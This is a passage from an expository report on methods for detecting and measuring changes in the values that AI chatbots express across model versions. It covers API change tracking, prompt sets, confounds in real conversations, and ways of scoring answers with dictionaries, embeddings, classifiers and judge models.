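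Some resellers may be running a different model from the one they name. *KBF* (2026) tested 42 endpoints on eleven reseller platforms, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company, and flagged 12 as inconsistent with the model they advertised. Ten of the 12 were for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive proprietary models, on which a reseller would save the most by substituting a cheaper one. Hosts that serve the advertised model can also differ from one another, so a test has to tolerate those differences and still catch a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports a test that stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary endpoints serving the advertised model. It could detect a substitute answering 10 percent of requests, using a few hundred requests that cost cents.

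The simplest precaution is to use the developer's own service. If the weights are open, researchers can download them and run both versions on the same machine, which also protects the study if every host drops the older version. If they must use a marketplace, they should specify a single host, turn off automatic switching between hosts and record the precision the host declares. Otherwise, they may compare an old version running at 16 bits with a new one running at 4 bits and attribute the whole difference to training.

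### Settings to hold fixed

The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, can change answers about politics or ethics without any change to the weights. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, report that xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Researchers who want to compare weights should use the API and send both versions the same system prompt, or none. But those results may not describe what most people see. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, found systematic differences in health answers between chat products and APIs. To measure what users encounter, researchers have to test the chat product and treat its hidden instructions as part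 of what may have changed.

Sampling temperature should be the same for both versions. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, however, Claude models from 4.7 onward reject any temperature but the default, and the API version of October 21, 2026 removes the setting for every model. Someone who questioned Opus 4.6 at a temperature of 0 therefore can't repeat the measurement on Opus 4.7, but they can question Opus 4.6 again at the default while that model is still available.

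Reasoning poses the same problem. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers offer different controls over it. Facchini switched reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4, set Claude's effort to low, and left Gemini's reasoning on because Google provides no way to turn it off. If the older version cannot reason and the newer one always does, no setting makes them equal. Researchers can then report only that the two versions differ as tested, and that reasoning may account for some of the difference.

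Web search should be off, unless the study is about search, because the pages it finds change from day to day. Memory should be off too, because it carries details about a user from one conversation into the next. Each question needs a fresh conversation, since a model that has just discussed border security may answer a question about immigration differently.

### Tracking token probabilities

Even a researcher who fixes all of this depends on the provider not to change the model between the first answer and the last. Checking for changes by asking hundreds of value questions every day would be expensive, but Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap method that uses the model's token probabilities instead of the text of its answers.

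Some APIs will return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. The method sends a prompt consisting of the letter "x," asks for one token of output, and saves these numbers. They wobble even when nothing has changed, because the provider processes many users' requests together and spreads them over different chips. So the method repeats the request and averages. For every token that appears in either the earlier or the later batch, it takes the average log probability in each batch, and then computes

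S = average over tokens of | later average − earlier average |

If a token is missing from one response, the method fills in the lowest value in that response. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.40, −1.60 and −3.00 last week and have averages of −0.55, −1.30 and −3.30 today. The differences are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30, so S, their mean, is 0.25. To test whether random variation could explain this, the method pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes S, repeating the process many times. If very few random splits give a value as large as 0.25, the endpoint has probably changed.

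Fine-tuning on any subject alters nearly all of a model's weights at once, so the change usually shows up after "x". Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models and found that the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less able to detect LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

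They then checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the most stability.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
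| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |

No provider confirmed any of the detected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one of the changes looks trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a new way of splitting text into tokens rather than a new model.

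The zero for OpenAI is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. To avoid false alarms, the live system raised a flag only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the example above would not have raised a flag, and light fine-tuning might not have either. The zero also doesn't contradict Facchini, because tracking ended in December 2025, only three months into the year that Facchini's comparison covers.

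The method works only where the provider reveals log probabilities, which was true of 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that needs only the output text in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied, so that either one may appear even at a temperature of zero. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the prompt then always gets the same token. They tried this on 131 endpoints. It requires setting the temperature as low as possible, which recent Claude models do not allow.

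Neither method distinguishes new weights from new chips or software, and neither gives any information about values. Detecting a change is a reason to ask the value questions again, while detecting none is some reason to treat answers collected over several weeks as coming from one version.

### Retirement and what developers promise

Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can ask it new questions. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and is due to retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. It gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned copy of them, on January 14, 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models.

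These dates affect judges as well as the models under study. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to label stances, and Huang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in October 2025. Anyone extending either study will need a different judge and will have to rescore the old answers with it before comparing them with new ones, which is possible only if someone kept the old answers.

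Anthropic has promised the most. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says it will keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes later access possible but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again "at some point," but so far it has made an exception only for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 and still offers to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* rules out any commitment to do the same for every model. OpenAI's policy contains no promise to keep weights, though some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Google Cloud describes its retired models as permanently deactivated.

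Researchers should therefore assume that access will end on the announced date. The notice period is their last chance to question the old version and its successor in the same week with the same settings.

### The case for continuous monitoring

Saving answers helps only with questions that someone thought to ask in time. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues for putting a wide range of questions to the major models every day or week and keeping a public record of the answers. Scholars who later study whether chatbots influenced an election will need to know what the chatbots answered at the time, which one-off audits will mostly have missed. The article also points out that models are part of larger products, with filters and personal memory that change on their own schedules.

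Metaxa and Engler run such a system, AI Watchman, which they use to query models on hundreds of topics every week. Its results suggest that GPT-4.1 refused more requests about Israel in August 2025. A month later, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, and its refusal rate returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler suggest that company policy might cause such changes but concede that they can't prove this from the data.

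Chance is also a plausible explanation. Checking two hundred topics weekly yields more than 10,000 readings a year for each model, and about ten of them would be one-in-a-thousand flukes even if nothing changed. Chauvin and colleagues recorded GPT-4.1's token probabilities for two weeks of that August and flagged no change at any OpenAI endpoint. That doesn't rule out a real change, because a new filter outside the model could raise refusals without affecting the response to "x." Running a cheap tracker alongside the weekly questions would at least narrow down the explanations.

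The argument for monitoring doesn't depend on these two episodes, because lost answers can't be recovered, whatever caused them to change. The main obstacle is money. Metaxa and Engler estimate that each prompt must be repeated 15 to 25 times for a reliable result, and this has to be done for every topic, language and model. They ask companies for cheaper research access, foundations and universities for shared infrastructure, and legislators for legal protection, since some social media companies have sued researchers.

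### What to store with each answer

| Store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full request, including any system prompt and earlier turns | A reworded question looks like drift |
| The model name requested and the name returned | A redirect goes unnoticed |
| The host and its declared precision | A change of host looks like a new version |
| Temperature, reasoning setting, length limit and API version | Answers cut short by a lower limit look less willing to take a side |
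| Whether search and memory were on, and any pages retrieved | A change in the news looks like a change in the model |
| Date and time | Nobody can match a shift to a known fault or update |
| The complete text of every repeat, including refusals | Nobody can apply a new list of values or a better judge |
| The judge's version, instructions and output | A stricter judge looks like a more cautious model |

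Facchini's study lacked one of these items, because the program that collected the answers in 2025 did not save the model name returned with each one. A saved file of prompts shows that the questions stayed the same, and for three of the models, billing records roughly match the amount of text sent. OpenAI's usage history no longer reaches back to September 2025, so for GPT-4.1, the only model that Facchini could test again, the only evidence of which version produced the first answers is the code that requested it. If OpenAI redirected those requests to another model, the shift over the year would be a difference between two models, and reanalyzing the answers could not rule that out.

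## Choosing the texts to compare

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the new version of its model has become blunter. It could ask the old and new versions to rate the importance of frankness from 1 to 6. It could send both the same request, such as one from a woman who wants help telling her brother what she thinks of his dull novel. Or it could compare each version's replies to manuscripts that users sent in ordinary use.

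Researchers can compare versions of a model using questionnaire items, such as ratings, a fixed set of open-ended prompts, such as a request about a novel, or real conversations, such as those involving manuscripts. Questionnaires give researchers the most control over what the model responds to, while real conversations contain the responses people actually read. The results can differ, so a shift in one kind of text is only weak evidence of a shift in another.

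### Questionnaires

A questionnaire gives both versions the same questions and a short list of permitted answers. It is inexpensive to run, and the answers are already numbers, so no judge is needed to score them. Researchers can also compare the models' answers with people's, because survey organizations have asked people around the world many of the same questions.

Users seldom ask a chatbot to rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. They are more likely to ask whether to leave a husband who drinks. A model could rate divorce at 8 and still steer most unhappy spouses toward counseling, because its advice also depends on caution, respect for the user's wishes and the details of the story. Questionnaires record the values a model states, while ordinary answers mostly show values without stating them, and training could change one kind of expression without changing the other.

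Limiting a model to a set of permitted answers can also hide a change. A new version that no longer gives opinions on abortion may still pick a number when instructed to. Small changes to the instructions also affect the results. Rozen and colleagues got a different pattern of scores when they told a model to answer as a particular kind of person. The best-known questionnaires appear all over the internet, along with explanations of what a high score means, so a model's answers may partly repeat text about the test from its training data.

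A questionnaire therefore works best as a quick check after every update. A change in scores is a good reason to look further, but the model's advice may have changed even if the scores haven't.

### A fixed set of open-ended prompts

With open-ended prompts, both versions get the same questions and answer as they would answer a user. Deciding what to ask is the hard part. Bhatia and colleagues asked about 11 topics, so they could not detect a shift on any other topic.

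In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write the questions, which let them cover a much wider range of questions. They wanted to find gaps in the guidelines that developers write for their models, but their method also suits a study of drift. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations. For each pair, a model wrote a user's question whose answer involves a trade-off between the two values.

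The question that set social equity against business effectiveness was whether an internet company serving both wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge the poorer customers less. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4's answers strongly favored the lower price, while GPT-4.1's emphasized profitability.

Many of these first questions were too mild to push a model toward either value, so the researchers had a model rewrite each one twice, with the user strongly favoring a different value each time. Many users in the finished set are pushy. In one query, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. This sets task adherence against business optimization, since the model can either write what the user ordered or warn that nobody can guarantee the saving.

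The researchers had Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each write about a third of the queries, because the models differed in style and in the subjects they tended to choose. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 queries. About 300,000 of these differed enough from one another that a model might respond to them differently.

### How the 0-to-6 scales work

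Zhang and colleagues collected answers to the queries from twelve models. When they asked a judge for a score directly, the scores were often inconsistent, so they split the scoring into two steps.

In the first step, Claude 4 Opus read a neutral query and its two slanted rewrites, then wrote a sample response for each score from 0 to 6 on each value. It had to vary the treatment of one value while keeping that of the other fixed. For the pricing question, a 6 on social equity might be an answer that calls cheap rural internet a moral duty, and a 0 might be one that says fairness is not the company's concern. In the second step, a judge compared each real answer with these samples and scored it on both values. Refusals get scores too, so a low score may mean that the model declined to help, not that its answer opposed the value.

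Because an answer can score high on both values, low on both, or anywhere in between, the scales are more informative than a forced choice. They let a researcher see whether a new version scores higher on equity and lower on business, or higher on both.

In the second step, the judge saw all twelve answers in one prompt, under the names of the models that wrote them, which is a weakness for measuring drift. A mildly egalitarian answer may look more extreme next to eleven that ignore fairness, so its score could change when the other answers do. The names could also influence the judge, which may have learned each model's reputation from its training text. To compare two versions, it would be safer to remove the names and give the judge one answer at a time.

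### What the filter does to the results

Most published work with this dataset uses only part of it. For each query, Zhang and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value and took the larger of the two:

D = max( SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2 )

They kept queries with a D of at least 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models were 3 or more points apart. They then removed some of the similar queries, keeping those with more disagreement where possible, which left 43,960 on which the twelve models disagreed. Hua and colleagues used this set for their rankings. Smaller sets cover disagreements between models from the same company, including 10,160 queries on which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini disagreed.

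Queries on which models disagree are good for detecting drift, since a small shift in a model's priorities is more likely to change the answer. But they misrepresent how models usually behave. Zhang and colleagues had three judge models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published guidelines. All five models passed on 76.1 percent of queries in a random sample from the full pool, but on only 17.9 percent of queries chosen because those five had disagreed. The models and judges were the same in both cases.

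The filter also exaggerates the gap between any two models used to select the queries. By construction, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are at least 3 points apart on all 10,160 queries in their set. Some of those gaps must be accidents of sampling, so a researcher who asked both models again would find a smaller average gap. The measurement therefore needs new answers from both versions. Better still, the researcher could choose the queries with one group of models and run the comparison on another group.

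Even with 43,960 queries, each involving two values, there are so many values that the average one appears in only about 27 queries. That's enough to compare broad groups of values but too few to say much about most individual ones. Zhang and colleagues used 26 broad categories when they described which values each model favored.

### What fixed prompts miss

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their list of values leans toward those that Claude expresses most. A value that Claude rarely expresses is unlikely to be on the list, so the questions might not detect a change in another company's model. The set also has few queries about serious biological and chemical risks, because safety measures blocked many attempts to write them. Testing whether a new version has become more careful with dangerous chemistry requires a different set.

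Each query is also a single message, whereas real users reply, object and add details. To test whether this matters, Hua and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model plays the user in a long conversation with the model under test. A judge then scores how far the tested model embodied each of two values. The team tried 20 pairs of values on four models, with four conversations per pair. The ranking from single queries correctly predicted the higher-scoring value more often than chance, though less well for GPT-4.1-mini.

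This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because Hua and colleagues picked the four models whose rankings had best predicted single answers, and pairs for which the rankings implied a strong preference. Long conversations could well turn out differently when a model's preference is weak.

A public set of prompts also becomes less reliable over time. Zhang and colleagues released theirs, so developers may now be training on it, deliberately or not. A later version of a model might then answer those prompts differently without having changed much elsewhere. It would be sensible to generate a second set in the same way and keep it private.

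### Real conversations

Real conversations show what users ask and how often they ask it, which no researcher could fully guess. They also include long exchanges in which a user pushes back or changes the subject. Usually only the provider has enough conversations for a proper sample, and privacy limits what outsiders can check.

The main problem is that the two versions receive different requests, and the requests strongly affect which values the answers express. In its write-up of the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, Anthropic found that Claude was disproportionately likely to mirror a user's values, for example by bringing up authenticity when the user did. In 28.2 percent of the conversations, it expressed strong support for the user's values. If more users talked about authenticity, its measured share would therefore rise even if the model treated every request as before.

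Data from live users can change even when the models stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used votes from people who compared the answers of two models and could mark both as bad. Votes of "both bad" made up 17.0 percent of the total, and their share rose over time even though each model's version was fixed. The study tested whether changes in the prompts, the set of models and the interface explained the rise, and attributed the rest to the people voting. Because this attribution is by elimination, an unmeasured change in the prompts would also be counted as users becoming pickier. A study of values in conversations has the same weakness, since unmeasured traits of the users can look like a property of the model.

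### Anthropic's study of three Claude models

The largest public comparison of this kind is *Claude's values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It used 309,815 conversations, all involving subjective tasks. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations all took place within the same two weeks in May 2026. This is an advantage over comparing conversations from before and after an update, because the news and the season were the same for all three models.

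The researchers sampled roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and language (the 20 most common on Claude.ai). They had grouped Huang and colleagues' values by hand into the 339 that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for. Claude also labeled the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that the researchers could control for all three. They could then test, for example, whether an answer was warmer than usual for that sort of request from that sort of user.

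The analysis produced four axes:

- Deference means accommodating what the user wants, and caution means guarding against risk and harm.
- Warmth means positivity and encouragement, and rigor means accuracy and precision.
- Depth means explaining the matter fully, and brevity means doing only what the user asked.
- Candor means being open about uncertainty, and execution means producing a polished and confident result.

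Only two axes, deference versus caution and warmth versus rigor, have ends that behave like true opposites. The Decoder reports that depth and brevity could both appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. It also specifies that the axes capture 15 percent of the variation that remained after the controls, which is a smaller share of the original total.

The models' positions, in standard deviations from the overall average, were as follows.

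| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | 0.14 toward deference | 0.09 toward deference | 0.24 toward caution |
| Warmth or rigor | 0.17 toward warmth | 0.10 toward rigor | about 0.07 toward rigor (inferred) |
| Depth or brevity | 0.14 toward brevity | 0.08 toward brevity | 0.23 toward depth |

The three models supplied equal shares of the sample, so their positions on each axis should average about zero, as they do in the other two rows. The figure inferred from this would make Opus 4.7 slightly less rigorous than Opus 4.6, which seems to contradict Anthropic's description of Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most toward rigor. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned toward candor and Opus 4.6 toward execution.

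Short descriptions that the labeling model wrote alongside its labels help explain these numbers. Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas, joked and offered comfort without judgment. Opus 4.6 got to the point and kept to what users asked for. Opus 4.7 more often warned of risks users hadn't asked about, challenged false assumptions and criticized users' work frankly. The largest shifts from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 were toward caution and depth, by about a third of a standard deviation each. Anthropic calls the differences between its models small relative to the variation across conversations, but structured and detectable.

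To show that the method works, Anthropic notes that the profiles match how its staff and users describe the models, and how it described Sonnet 4.6 at launch. The Decoder objects that agreement with a company's own descriptions is not an independent check. Users' comments are a little more independent, although some users had presumably read the launch announcement. The Decoder also notes that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, produced the labels. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but it could not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

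### The differences between languages

The language of the conversation mattered most on two axes, warmth versus rigor and candor versus execution. Claude was warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian. It leaned furthest toward candor in Dutch and toward execution in Indonesian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is.

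These differences occur within a single version, so they are not drift. They would produce apparent drift, though, if a new version attracted more Hindi speakers and nobody adjusted for it. Anthropic avoided this by sampling the languages equally. But Indonesian then counts as much as English in every model's average, whatever their shares of traffic, so the averages do not describe what a typical user sees.

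Conversations alone can't show whether the language or the speakers cause the difference. People who write to Claude in Hindi may want different things than people who write in Russian do, in ways that labels for task and topic miss. Translating a fixed set of prompts into each language can help separate the two causes. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and two OpenAI models on translated prompts about sensitive topics. The models' judgments still varied with the language, although no users were involved. This makes a real effect of language more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the result for Hindi, because the test scored how favorable the answers were to each topic, not how warm they were.

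### What the controls cannot remove

Claude.ai users can choose their model, which is probably the most serious problem for comparing versions. Two people may both ask for feedback on a short story, with the same task and topic and no stated values. One chooses Opus 4.7 because they want tough criticism and have heard that it gives it. The other chooses Sonnet 4.6 because they find it encouraging. Their follow-up questions will differ, and so will the answers, even if the two models would have responded identically to the same person. Price and default settings can also lead different kinds of users to different models, for example if one model is free and another requires a subscription.

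This kind of sorting probably exaggerates the differences between models, because people tend to choose the model they expect to give them what they want. It could also understate the differences. Someone who finds Opus 4.7 too cautious may start by asking it to skip the warnings, which would make its answers look less cautious than they would be with an average user. The published figures don't show how much of the 0.33 gap between the two Opus models comes from either effect.

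Controlling for the user's values in a long conversation removes some of the model's real influence from the result, because what the user writes depends partly on what the model wrote before. If a warm first reply leads the user to open up about family, the user's later messages will express warmer values, and the warmth of the conversation will be attributed to the user. But leaving the user's values out would be worse, because Claude mirrors them so often. A reasonable compromise is to label only the user's first message, which no reply can have affected.

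A provider could keep users' own choice of version from skewing the comparison by assigning users to versions at random for a few weeks. The two groups would then be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Any difference in the answers would have to come from the versions, the software around them, or chance. Outsiders can't run such an experiment, but they can ask whether the provider did.

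### When the mix of conversations changes

A change in the kinds of request can even reverse a result. Suppose a company sorts the conversations of two versions, A and B, into advice and editing, and counts those in which the model expresses warmth.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth in advice chats | 60% | 55% |
| Warmth in editing chats | 20% | 15% |
| Advice as a share of traffic | 50% | 75% |
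| Warmth in all chats | 40% | 45% |

Version B is 5 points less warm than A in both advice and editing chats, yet 5 points warmer overall. This happens because advice chats are much warmer than editing chats in both versions, and B has more advice chats. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It is a composition effect, a change in an average that comes from a different mix of texts. The dispute over fiction in Google's books centers on the same kind of effect.

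The overall rate R is the sum over all categories of w × r, where w is a category's share of the traffic and r is the rate of warmth within it. For version A this is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, and for version B it is 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 15 = 45. To remove the effect of the mix, keep B's rates but give them A's shares:

0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 15 = 35

With equal traffic, B would have shown warmth in 35 percent of its chats, 5 points fewer than A. The whole change can also be split into two parts:

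R_B − R_A = Σ (w_B − w_A) × r_A + Σ w_B × (r_B − r_A)

The first sum is the effect of the change in traffic mix. Advice's share of traffic rose by 25 points and editing's fell by 25, so the sum is 0.25 × 60 − 0.25 × 20 = +10. The second sum is the effect of the change in behavior, 0.75 × (−5) + 0.25 × (−5) = −5. The two add up to the 5-point rise that a dashboard would have shown.

The split is the same with either version's traffic only because both rates fell by the same amount. Suppose warmth in editing had stayed at 20 percent and only warmth in advice had fallen. The effect of behavior would then be −3.75 points with B's traffic but −2.5 with A's. Both figures are valid, so an analyst can report both or take the average.

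Which overall number to report depends on the question. If a developer wants to know whether training made the model less warm, the fall from 40 to 35 is the relevant result. A psychologist who wants to know how much warmth users now encounter would report the unadjusted rise from 40 to 45, because users did have more warm conversations.

Reweighting can only correct for categories that someone has labeled. If version B's advice chats are mostly about taxes, while version A's were mostly about breakups, the 5-point fall within advice could come from the difference in topics, and the model may not have changed at all. Finer categories help until there are too few conversations in each. Ten tasks, twenty topics and twenty languages make 4,000 combinations, so even 100,000 conversations per version would leave an average of 25 in each, and many combinations would be empty. A regression needs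 less data if it assumes that the effects of task, topic and language simply add up. That assumption fails if, for example, a new version is less warm only when it gives medical advice in Russian.

A provider can avoid most of this by taking the opening messages of real conversations, with the users' permission, and sending each one to both versions. Both versions then receive the same requests, with the variety of real use. This works only for the opening message, because the user's next message was a response to the original version's answer. To compare longer conversations, the provider would need a model to play the user, as in Petri, and would then be measuring how each version responds to a simulated person.

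## Scoring the texts and checking what the scores mean

Once two versions have answered the same messages, someone has to turn thousands of answers into numbers. Researchers can count words, measure distances between texts, run a classifier trained on labeled examples, or ask a judge. These methods can disagree about even a short answer. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home, and a model replies:

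"Your sister says a loyal daughter would never put your father in a home. I don't think loyalty requires that. He has fallen three times since June, and you are exhausted. Visit two places with him and let him choose."

Most readers would agree that this answer gives weight to the father's safety, the daughter's health and the father's right to choose. It mentions loyalty twice, but only to reject the sister's idea of what loyalty requires.

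### Counting words

The simplest program counts words from a value dictionary, as the book studies did with their lists. "Loyal" and "loyalty" are two of the answer's 40 words, so the answer scores 5 percent for loyalty. The count doesn't account for "I don't think" or for the first sentence reporting the sister's opinion. It also misses the concern for safety, because the answer mentions falls without using a word like "safe."

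*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) notes that the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0, a popular list of moral words, counts "father" toward authority and "mother" toward care. The care-home answer would therefore get a point for authority that the same advice about a mother would not. Version 2.0 also omits more than half the words in the original dictionary, so a result can depend on which version a researcher uses.

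Stock phrases are a particular problem when scoring chatbot answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, counted typical refusal phrases in the answers of 25 models and compared the counts with people's ratings of how guarded each model was. The correlation was −0.42, so models that used more of these phrases tended to seem less guarded. Contreras dropped the measure, which would have seemed reasonable without the human ratings.

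### Tracing one word through training

Exact matching works much better when the question is about the word itself. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) treated a model's checkpoints as a historical corpus, the way linguists treat books from successive decades. They tracked the word "wait," which reasoning models often write before they recheck a step. "Wait" doesn't express a value, but the same method could track a phrase such as "I can't help with that."

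They gave each checkpoint the same set of math problems and counted how often "wait" appeared, in any spelling. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage, the word appeared 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main stage of text prediction and 4.03 times after a further stage on selected material that included worked-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the finished base model raised the rate to about 12.7.

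Kou and colleagues looked at 18 models whose base versions lacked the word. After reinforcement learning, it was still almost absent in 17 of them, even though their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. This counts against the common view that reinforcement learning taught models to stop and reconsider. Word counts can therefore show when a word appeared and rule out some explanations for it, and anyone can repeat them without a judge.

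Counts of the word "wait" don't show what the word does. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partly finished solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, the word appeared after 47.1 percent of the solutions with errors and 19.9 percent of the correct ones. Afterward, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 percent. The word still signaled errors, but the model also used it more readily when nothing was wrong, so the same count means something different at each checkpoint.

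The count also depends heavily on the sampling temperature. At 0.6 instead of 1.0, the final checkpoint wrote "wait" 76.5 times per thousand tokens.

### Distances between texts

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A simple way to score loyalty is to average the embeddings of all the words in an answer, do the same for a few seed words about loyalty, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two results:

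similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging the word vectors discards word order, so the care-home answer would have nearly the same average vector if it said the opposite, that loyalty did require keeping the father at home.

The Mformer study tested this method on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labeled with moral foundations. It reported AUC, the probability that a random text with the label scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged embeddings scored between 0.51 and 0.59, which was worse than counting words. Embeddings of whole sentences, combined with a simple statistical model trained on labeled examples, scored between 0.76 and 0.81. The improvement could have come from either the sentence embeddings or the training.

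Embeddings are more useful for detecting a change when nobody knows what to look for. Kou and colleagues grouped the uses of "wait" by their embeddings and compared the mix of groups at different checkpoints. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix, OLMo-3's base model and its final checkpoint differed by 0.05, while two halves of the base model's own text differed by 0.002. This kind of result doesn't show what changed, though. If a new version starts using bullet points, its embeddings may shift even though its advice is the same, so someone has to read answers from the groups that grew.

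### Trained classifiers

Mformer is a set of five classifiers, one per moral foundation. Its developers made them by fine-tuning a small language model on most of those 87,135 labeled texts. Mformer's AUC was 0.83 to 0.85. It considers the surrounding words, so it can do better than a dictionary with a word like "bully," which may be a noun or a verb.

But its developers trained it to detect whether a text concerns a foundation, and they merged praise and condemnation into one label. A high loyalty score would be correct for the care-home answer, and also for an answer that told the woman she owed it to her father to keep him at home. A model could therefore defend family loyalty in one version and dismiss it in the next without any change in its score.

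Classifiers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on four collections that Mformer had not trained on, testing five foundations in each. Simply prompting GPT-4o-mini worked best in 12 of the 20 comparisons, though Mformer remained better on texts like those in its training data. A chatbot's careful paragraphs don't much resemble tweets. If the new version's writing resembles tweets even less than the old version's, the classifier may make more mistakes on it.

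### A judge with a rubric

A judge reads the whole answer, so it can usually tell that the loyal-daughter remark is the sister's and that the model disagrees with it. The score reflects this only if the rubric requires the judge to record it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, recorded stance in two steps. One model picked out which of Schwartz's ten values a text contained. A second labeled the text's stance on each value as +1 if it encouraged acting on the value, −1 if it discouraged this, and 0 if it was neutral. The care-home answer might get +1 for security and self-direction and −1 for conformity, since it advises the woman not to give in to her sister's expectations.

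Rakshit and colleagues compared the judge's labels with people's on 240 examples. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters agree 80 percent of the time and chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, κ is 0.6. The judge's agreement with people was about 0.62, compared with 0.81 between two people.

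Judge models can also be influenced by an answer's length. Contreras had people and three judge models rate how much unrequested material, such as preambles and disclaimers, the answers of 25 models contained. Across the 25 models, the judge models' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and people's ratings at 0.44. If a newer version writes longer answers, judge models may rate them as containing more unrequested material than people would.

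### Keeping the scale fixed

Scores for two versions are comparable only if the same judge, with the same instructions, produced both sets. The safest judge is an open-weight model that the researchers run themselves. If they use a commercial model, they should name a dated snapshot and score all the answers in a single batch. If they score the old version's answers in May and the new version's in November, any change to the judge in between will look like drift in the values the tested model expresses.

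The judge should see one answer at a time, with the two versions' answers shuffled together and no model names or other clues to which version wrote each one. If the judge instead sees both answers and picks the more cautious one, its choice can depend on the order in which they appear. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight models compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4 percent of cases. Averaging over both orders removes the preference for a position, but it turns every reversed verdict into a tie, which can hide a real difference.

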